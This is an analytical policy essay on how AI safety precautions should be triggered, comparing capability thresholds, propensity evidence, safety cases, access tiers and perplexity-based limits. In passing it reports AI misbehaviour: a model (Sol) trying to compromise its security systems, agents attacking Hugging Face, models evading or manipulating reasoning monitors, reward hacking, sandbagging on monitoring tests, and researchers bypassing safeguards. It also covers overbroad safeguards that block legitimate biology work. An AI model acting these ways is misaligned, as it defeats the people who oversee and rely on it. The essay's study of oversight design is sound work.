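Biologists lost more access than security staff. Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with classifiers that blocked almost all biology questions and sent them to a less capable model. The blocks affected people trying to understand symptoms or lab results. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) announced an August update that cut the number of biology questions sent to the weaker model by about 85%. After the update, Fable 5 still sent questions on virology, toxicology and molecular design to that model, and Anthropic acknowledged that professionals could not yet use Fable 5 for biology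 research or drug development.

Anthropic gives two reasons for starting so broadly. Misuse in biology could be catastrophic, and waiting for more precise classifiers would have delayed the whole model by weeks or months. The second reason makes the early blocking easier to justify, since the alternative was no Fable 5 for anyone, but it applies less well to blocks that persist. On its help page for later versions, up to Fable 5.2, Anthropic still promises users fewer false positives than they get today.

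Most of these burdens come from safeguards against misuse. Evidence that the model was well aligned would not have removed the reason for those safeguards, because a model that never exceeds its instructions can still help a person make a weapon. These cases therefore show that capability triggers can impose large burdens, but they give little support for exempting models that behave well.

Precautions against the model's own actions can also disrupt legitimate work. OpenAI warned that Astra's safeguards could slow, pause or stop such work, including long-running tasks and tasks that have no apparent connection to security. People using ChatGPT or OpenAI's coding tool may be able to review a paused action and continue, but for businesses that connect their own software to the model, the task stops. Axios reports that limiting Astra's hacking abilities will also prevent some defensive work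 by businesses and government agencies.

Some of the burden of monitoring should fall as behaviour improves, even if the rule does not change, because a model like Astra would commit fewer real violations. Monitoring it would still use computing power and produce false alarms.

Caution followed a model's reputation in June 2026, when the United States government imposed export controls on Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. It did so after learning that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and used it to identify software flaws. Anthropic could not check users' nationality quickly enough to block only the users the controls covered, so it suspended both models for everyone on 12 June. Fable 5 returned on 1 July. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), several less capable models could find the same flaws, and every model the company tested could write the one demonstration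 attack in the report.

If Anthropic's account is right, the order applied to the wrong model, but evidence about propensity would not have corrected the mistake. A comparison with what weaker models could already do would have been more useful. Anthropic responded with a classifier that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also flags more harmless requests during routine coding. Katie Moussouris, a security specialist quoted in Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026), had argued that any fix would make the model less useful to defenders.

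Precautions can also reduce what outsiders learn about a model. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that several independent organisations could not fully evaluate Fable 5 because the safeguards refused some test questions or sent them to Claude Opus 4.8. Some testers withheld their private questions because Anthropic would keep them for 30 days. Both problems make it harder to gather evidence that might justify relaxing the precautions.

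Defenders of caution reply that a missed danger does more harm than a false alarm. This reply is strong when the precaution is brief and easy to reverse. If OpenAI's staff pause a training job over an alert that turns out to be false, they may lose only some computing time. The reply is weaker when the precaution blocks medical research for months, because those losses accumulate and may include delayed treatments.

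### What developers gain from better evidence

If a trigger depends only on capability, a developer gets no relief for showing that its model behaves well. The developer then has less reason to pay for careful propensity tests, or to improve the model's behaviour beyond what customers notice. This is an inference from *Thinking About Propensity Evaluations*, which suggests that developers of dangerous models might have to show that the propensity for dangerous behaviour is below a set level. It also notes that policymakers might instead require developers to remove or lock away dangerous capabilities, which would make propensity tests less useful.

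The lost incentive is smaller than it first appears, because customers prefer agents that stay within their instructions, and a model that sets off fewer alarms finishes more work. OpenAI also requires Astra-based models to pass alignment tests before staff can use them widely, so a bad result delays internal use. But customers rarely encounter the severe misbehaviour that matters most, and ruling it out can take hundreds of millions of test runs. Few developers would pay for such strong evidence if it didn't change the precautions they had to take.

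Rewarding the evidence can also distort testing. Suppose a developer pays the full 10 units for the shared safeguard but would bear little of the harm from a catastrophe. It would gain almost 10 units from an exemption, whereas B thinks society would gain at most 3.6 and A thinks society would lose about 18. The developer would therefore have reason to spend heavily on tests that make its model look good, even if nobody learned anything from them. *Thinking About Propensity Evaluations* warns that companies will use propensity tests for "safetywashing", making a system appear safer than it is.

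Experts surveyed by Schuett and colleagues shared this concern about companies' interests. On a scale from −2 (strong disagreement) to 2 (strong agreement), they gave an average score of 1.54 to the statement that conflicts of interest can influence how thresholds are set, the second-highest score among the survey's 98 statements. The statement that companies may downplay risks to stay below thresholds averaged 1.44.

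A capability threshold is harder to dispute when the test has a clear result. If a model writes a working attack on a hardened browser, its developer cannot change that result by choosing gentler scenarios. A propensity test gives the developer more choices, including how much pressure to apply and how to describe the tools. A developer that wanted a low score for o4-mini could have kept the alarming tool names and reported 16% instead of 59%.

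Capability thresholds lose much of this advantage when the evidence is unclear or only the developer can see it. Respondents outside the private sector agreed more strongly than those inside it that the limits of current tests make capability thresholds hard to set and evaluate, with average scores of 1.46 and 0.67. The statement with the most support in the survey, at 1.56, was that outsiders should be able to verify thresholds. Outside testers can come close to verifying hacking thresholds if developers give them enough access. They cannot come close with Anthropic's threshold for automated research, because it can depend on unpublished forecasts.

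## Rules that combine capability and propensity

In several designs, capability determines when precautions begin, and evidence about behaviour, access or oversight helps determine what those precautions should be. These designs treat a capable model that behaves well, like Astra, quite differently from a less capable one that behaves badly, like Sol. Each design also gives developers a new way to cheat.

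### Capability decides when an argument is due

In the design closest to Anthropic's current policy, a developer whose model crosses a capability threshold has to produce a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes a safety case as an organised argument, able to withstand challenge, that the risks of using a system in a particular setting are acceptable. A model's good behaviour cannot exempt it from the threshold, but the developer can use that behaviour as evidence in the safety case. *All the Lab's AI Safety Plans*, a comparison of company policies in 2025, quotes an earlier duty of this kind from Anthropic's policy. The company had to write an "affirmative case" that identified the most immediate risks from models pursuing misaligned goals and explained how it had reduced them.

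Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, sort the arguments a developer might use into four kinds. For a model that might break into a hospital's network, they would be:

- **Inability:** the model could not break in even if it, or someone using it, tried.
- **Control:** the model has the skill, but the isolation, monitoring and permission limits around it would stop it.
- **Trustworthiness:** the model could get past those safeguards, but it reliably behaves as its developer intends.
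- **Deference:** AI advisers judge that the model is safe, and the developer has good reason to trust their judgement.

Inability arguments rely on capability tests. Control arguments rely on tests of the safeguards, usually on the assumption that the model is trying to defeat them. Trustworthiness arguments require evidence about propensity. Deference arguments require it too, because an AI adviser with aims of its own might approve a dangerous model. In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026) describes a plan for OpenAI to build an automated AI researcher and work with it on alignment, which could take the company some way towards deference.

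Clymer and colleagues expect developers to rely more on the later arguments in this list as AI systems become more powerful. The earlier formula, which multiplies the chance of an attempt by the chance that it succeeds, helps explain why. Suppose a developer must keep the risk from misalignment at or below 0.1%.

| Model | Chance of success without safeguards | Share of successes that safeguards prevent | Highest acceptable chance of an attempt |
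|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 0.1% | None needed | 100% |
| Capable | 10% | 95% | 20% |
| Very capable | 50% | 80% | 1% |

The weak model's developer can rely on inability alone, while the capable model's developer relies mainly on control. The very capable model evades its safeguards more often, so its developer has to show that it will almost certainly never try. Showing that a model with a million uses meets even the 20% limit would take about 13 million clean test runs. To avoid relying on propensity, the capable model's developer would need safeguards that stopped 99% of the attempts that would otherwise succeed.

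Under this design, Astra's good behaviour would count as some evidence, but only in the argument about misalignment. The argument about thieves would still have to rely on inability or control, because a thief can retrain the model. A badly behaved model below the threshold would not need a safety case. However, the claim that it is below the threshold is itself an inability argument, and a record of deception weakens that argument. A consistent developer would consider that record when deciding whether the model is below the threshold.

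The easiest way to game this design is to write a persuasive argument based on weak evidence, especially if the developer also judges the argument. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think a promise to write a viable safety case is easier to game than a limit on a concrete number. A rule should also state in advance whether the developer may proceed if outside reviewers accept the conclusion but not the evidence, as METR's reviewers did with Anthropic's August report. Pachocki wants company commitments to become widely mandated safety standards, which outside auditors, government agencies or international bodies could enforce.

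### Safety cases for training runs

OpenAI's September 2026 guidelines, *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, apply the idea earlier than most policies do, asking for safety documentation before a frontier reinforcement learning run continues. The type of training triggers the requirement, whether or not anyone has shown that the model has crossed a hacking or weapons threshold. The research model that carried out most of the attack on Hugging Face would probably have needed this documentation, even though OpenAI never planned to release the model.

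At this stage, a safety case has to rely mainly on control, since OpenAI depends on isolation and monitoring during research. Earlier the same month, Pachocki wrote that the ability to check alignment methods is arguably even more important than the methods themselves, because nobody has a satisfactory theory of how trained behaviour carries over to new situations. OpenAI has mainly checked them by reading what models write as they reason. This is becoming less reliable because models' reasoning is increasingly mixed with messages and tool use that the company has to supervise, and because models are getting better at manipulating their own reasoning. Pachocki therefore expects confidence in monitoring to limit AI progress more and more, and proposes building safety cases step by step as models become more capable.

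A precaution that covers every frontier run also leaves less room to move work elsewhere. The Next Web's *OpenAI's chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed* reports that OpenAI moved Astra into more secure environments in August. Within a week, the number of computing chips assigned to models of Astra's class fell by 59.2%, while the number assigned to other models rose by 17.2%, offsetting about 85% of the decline. These figures imply that the total fell by about 2%. The shift may have been safer, since the other models were less capable, but it barely slowed the company's work overall.

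A developer could still avoid the guidelines by keeping a training run just below whatever counts as "frontier". The guidelines might also miss a weaker model that behaved badly, because it would fall below the same threshold. Astra would need documentation despite its good record, although the documentation could include that record.

### One-way rules

Propensity tests show danger more reliably than safety, so there is reason to treat good and bad results differently. Under a one-way rule, a developer could add precautions on evidence of bad behaviour, but could not remove protections against theft and misuse on evidence of good behaviour. Good behaviour could still justify relaxing precautions aimed only at the model's own conduct. Astra would keep its secured weights and misuse classifiers, but might eventually need less monitoring for unauthorised actions. Sol would get more monitoring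 because it had tried to compromise the security systems around it, as would a much less capable model with a similar record.

Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, propose sorting AI systems into three tiers to decide who may use them. Anyone could use the lowest tier, which is for learning. The middle tier, for research and development, would have controls such as registration that tighten as capability rises. Only vetted organisations could use the highest tier, frontier systems, and nobody could download their weights. A system's tier depends on its capability, autonomy, area of use, purpose and safety record. The rule is largely one-way, because a system goes in the highest tier that any of these factors indicates. A developer therefore cannot get a powerful model into the lowest tier by calling it educational.

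A good safety record gives users the broadest access the tier allows, but does not move the system down a tier. If evidence of safety is missing, or testers have shown that the safeguards can be removed, users get the narrowest access the tier allows, or the system moves up a tier until its developer supplies the evidence. Toh and Jain ask whether safeguards survive deliberate retraining, and cite a team that undid the safety training of a 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model for under $200 of computing.

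Under a simple one-way rule, a propensity test can only add to a developer's burdens, so developers have a reason not to look for bad behaviour. Toh and Jain's treatment of missing evidence reduces this problem, because a developer that doesn't test can end up in a higher tier. The developer could still run tests that are unlikely to find bad behaviour, so an outside body would need to choose or check the tests.

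False alarms could also accumulate. If a model took 20 independent tests, each with a 5% chance of wrongly finding bad behaviour, there would be a 64% chance of at least one false finding. A fair rule would let the developer overturn a finding by showing that the test was faulty, but not by pointing to good results on other tests.

Placing a system in the highest tier that any one indication supports can also be too strict. Under Toh and Jain's scheme, any system offered for operational use in aviation belongs in the frontier tier. A modest airline crew-scheduling program could therefore face the same kind of access rules as a model that can attack hardened networks.

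### A separate trigger for each pathway

A developer could instead have separate triggers for misuse, misalignment and accident, much as Google DeepMind already does for the first two. The misuse trigger would depend on how much the model could help a criminal. The misalignment trigger could combine the model's ability to evade control with its tendency to exceed its instructions. Astra might then face strict rules on who can use it but lighter ones on what it can do unattended, and Sol the reverse. Basing each precaution on the most relevant evidence would answer much of the objection that precautions are applied to the wrong models.

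The drawback is that people again have to agree on the source of the threat. Observer A, who worries mainly about criminals, would want a strict misuse trigger and see little point in a strict misalignment one, while Observer B would want the opposite. A pathway that nobody worries about enough might have no trigger. Accidents are the most likely to be left out, as they mostly are in current company policies.

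Pachocki gives another reason to doubt that separate triggers will stay separate. A very capable agent trained to do harm may generalise from that training and do something more extreme than its trainer intended. He expects the boundary between misuse and autonomous misaligned action to blur as AI systems gain agency. A misuse rule that relied on restraining the human would fail once the agent could act without that person.

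Separate triggers also give a developer a reason to classify an incident under whichever pathway has the lightest requirements. It might classify an unauthorised attack as a configuration error, which requires a better checklist, rather than as misalignment, which could delay a release. Misclassification need not be dishonest, because early accounts can be incomplete. Anthropic, for example, changed its account of its testing incidents as it learned more. A rule could limit this problem by counting an incident towards every pathway it plausibly fits until investigators rule some out.

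The choice of pathway can also determine which uses a policy covers. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* applies to released models, and in some cases to internal models where the risk comes from evading oversight. It seems not to cover an employee who uses an unreleased model to plan a crime, unless the plan also involves evading oversight.

### Triggers on access and reliance

Precautions can also depend on what people allow a system to do. In this design, a highly capable model needs stricter precautions when it gains access to important systems or people begin to rely on it heavily. Developers could then either produce more evidence or give the model less access. Astra could work in an isolated environment without proof that it would behave well anywhere else. A weaker but badly behaved agent would need precautions once it could delete a hospital's files, so this design can catch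 some accidents and misalignment that a threshold for dangerous skills would miss.

Toh and Jain suggest five levels of autonomy for such a rule. At level 0, a system only answers prompts. At level 1, it uses tools within a single turn, and a person confirms what it does. At level 2, it carries out longer plans with human checkpoints. At level 3, it works for long periods with authority to act on the outside world. At level 4, it can acquire resources, create other agents or change how it is deployed. Systems at levels 3 and 4 move towards the frontier tier even if their measured capability would put them in the middle one.

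Reliance on AI can grow quickly without a new model. The Next Web reports that before June 2026, AI agents at OpenAI worked less in total than its human researchers, but by mid-August they were doing 3.1 workdays for every human workday. A company that checks its reliance only when it releases a model could miss such a change.

A developer might stay below level 3 on paper by having a person approve every step, even if that person approved hundreds of steps a day without reading them. It could also divide a job among many agents with narrow permissions. The agents that attacked Hugging Face had separate tasks but shared their discoveries, so a rule would have to count what connected agents can do together. Regulators would need records of what the agents did and how often people stopped them, as well as the agents' written permissions.

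If the developer publishes a model's weights, it can no longer control or observe what the model has access to. Anyone can connect a downloaded copy to tools, combine it with other models or pass it on. Whoever applies the rule would then have to assume wide access from the start, and the rule would work much like an ordinary capability trigger.

### Limits on general capability

OpenAI has recently argued for a broader kind of trigger. Its statement *People must remain in control of the future* (Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and OpenAI, 30 November 2026) calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Downes (2026), in a short commentary of the same title, says the limits would change over time and developers would have to show that their safeguards were sufficient before passing each one. Downes is sceptical and reads the statement as a fancy way of saying that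 there are no limits.

The company's chief scientist had made a more specific proposal eight days earlier. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, wants developers to compare their models by how well they predict text. During pretraining, the first and broadest stage of training, a model learns to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word. Pretraining loss measures how badly it does this on text it has not seen:

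**loss = −(1/N) × the sum, over N tokens, of ln(probability the model gave to the correct token)**

Perplexity is *e* raised to the power of the loss, so both numbers fall as prediction improves. If a model always gave the correct token a probability of one half, its loss would be about 0.69 and its perplexity 2.

*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) describes the figures OpenAI released with the proposal, which give the loss of 13 models since GPT-3.5 on a fixed sample of the company's own code that it kept out of training. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that loss fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to under 0.8 for the newest models. A fall from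 0.8 to 0.7 would take about eight months at the recent pace, compared with four and a half years at the earlier one. The acceleration might be partly a measurement artefact, because the sample of code is small.

*OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes the central paragraph of the proposal. Developers would commit to "common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements". They would not cross a limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a concrete milestone, such as a successor to the monitors that read models' written reasoning. Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities when loss reaches about 0.68 to 0.70, but does not know what they will be, and says that developers may not be testing for them yet. He has not said where the first limit should be or when it should begin.

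This uncertainty is the best argument for the design. A hacking threshold can guard against attacks regardless of who intends them, but somebody first has to think of testing for hacking. A limit on general capability could also cover dangerous skills that nobody has anticipated. The milestone also suits the hedge, because better monitoring helps against misuse, misalignment and accident. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) collects evidence that models with lower pretraining loss can do more without writing out their reasoning. If so, progress towards the limit also weakens the monitoring that developers now rely on, which is a good reason to tie the limit to the milestone.

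Under this rule, a successor to Astra that crossed the capability limit would have to wait for better monitoring even if it behaved perfectly in tests, while a weaker model could continue even if it behaved badly. Propensity evidence would still matter indirectly, because developers would have to show that they could detect bad behaviour when it occurred.

### Kaplan's reply

Anthropic's chief science officer replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Kaplan welcomed the proposal and published Anthropic's own loss curve, but argued that loss has three drawbacks as the basis for a limit: it does not capture what models learn from reinforcement learning after pretraining, developers can manipulate it, and limiting it could push them towards more dangerous methods.

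Kaplan compared loss with Anthropic's internal index of overall capability to illustrate what loss misses. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report, gives the index scores for four OpenAI models. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary, adds those models' losses and three Claude models.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Anthropic's capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
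| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Nearly the same for all three Claude models | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | Nearly the same for all three Claude models | 133 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Nearly the same for all three Claude models | 140 |

GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss, yet o1 scored 15.5 points higher. A loss limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, the more capable model. OpenAI's longer record supports Kaplan's point. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), a post on Mowshowitz's blog Don't Worry About the Vase, notes that loss barely differed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years later. A limit just below that level would have allowed nearly all of OpenAI's progress over the period, but not the larger GPT-4.5.

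Developers could manipulate the measure by raising a model's loss without making the model much weaker. Larsen and colleagues give the extreme example of a model that never writes the letter Z, which would have infinite perplexity on any text containing that letter but could still be extremely capable. Developers could also hide a large improvement more subtly. If a model assigned the correct token a probability about 3,000 times too low on one token in every hundred, its loss would rise by 0.08, for example from 0.68 to 0.76. Auditors would have to inspect the training data and methods, and perhaps train the model briefly to reveal hidden capabilities.

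Even honest measurements are hard to compare. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic splits text into more tokens per word than OpenAI, which makes each token easier to predict. Suppose two models predict the same passage equally well, with a total loss of 104. If one splits it into 130 tokens and the other into 160, their losses per token are 0.80 and 0.65. Only the second would appear to have passed Pachocki's window. Measuring loss per character would correct this, and Larsen and colleagues think a third party could fairly easily create a shared set of test data. Kaplan's figures for OpenAI and Anthropic come from different code, so a reader can compare the slopes of the two curves but not their heights.

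Kaplan's third objection is the most serious for a rule meant to reduce misalignment. Developers who could not improve pretraining would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which rewards models for results and may teach them to cheat. 凤凰网 reports that Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to recent incidents. OpenAI found something similar after the Hugging Face attack. A limit could therefore produce models that were less capable in one respect but more inclined to break rules.

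Kaplan suggests tracking loss alongside overall capability after training, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. A developer that shifted its effort to reinforcement learning would then still show progress on at least one of these measures. The ability to evade monitoring is especially relevant to the milestone, but a misaligned model would have most reason to underperform on that measure.

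Pachocki's proposal already includes "other measurements", and Larsen and colleagues say he lists progress outside pretraining among its difficulties, so the disagreement is narrower than it may seem. Larsen and colleagues think further training may already be enough to turn an existing pretrained model into a superhuman AI researcher, which could then help build more capable systems despite the limit. Research into better pretraining would also continue, so developers who later lifted the limit, or one that broke it, could apply years of unused discoveries at once. In a comment on Davidmanheim's post, Zach Stein-Perlman prefers limits on computing power, or delays before developers use new models, partly because nobody yet knows how to get strong evidence that it is safe to resume.

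That last difficulty applies to any limit that developers lift when oversight improves. Developers could declare the milestone met once a new monitor performed well on easy tests. A stricter milestone would require the monitor to catch past incidents, including the Mythos 5 attack that an earlier monitor missed, and to keep working when a capable model tried to evade it. Larsen and colleagues would support even a simple limit on loss if a reasonable third party judged compliance, but Pachocki has not said who that would be.
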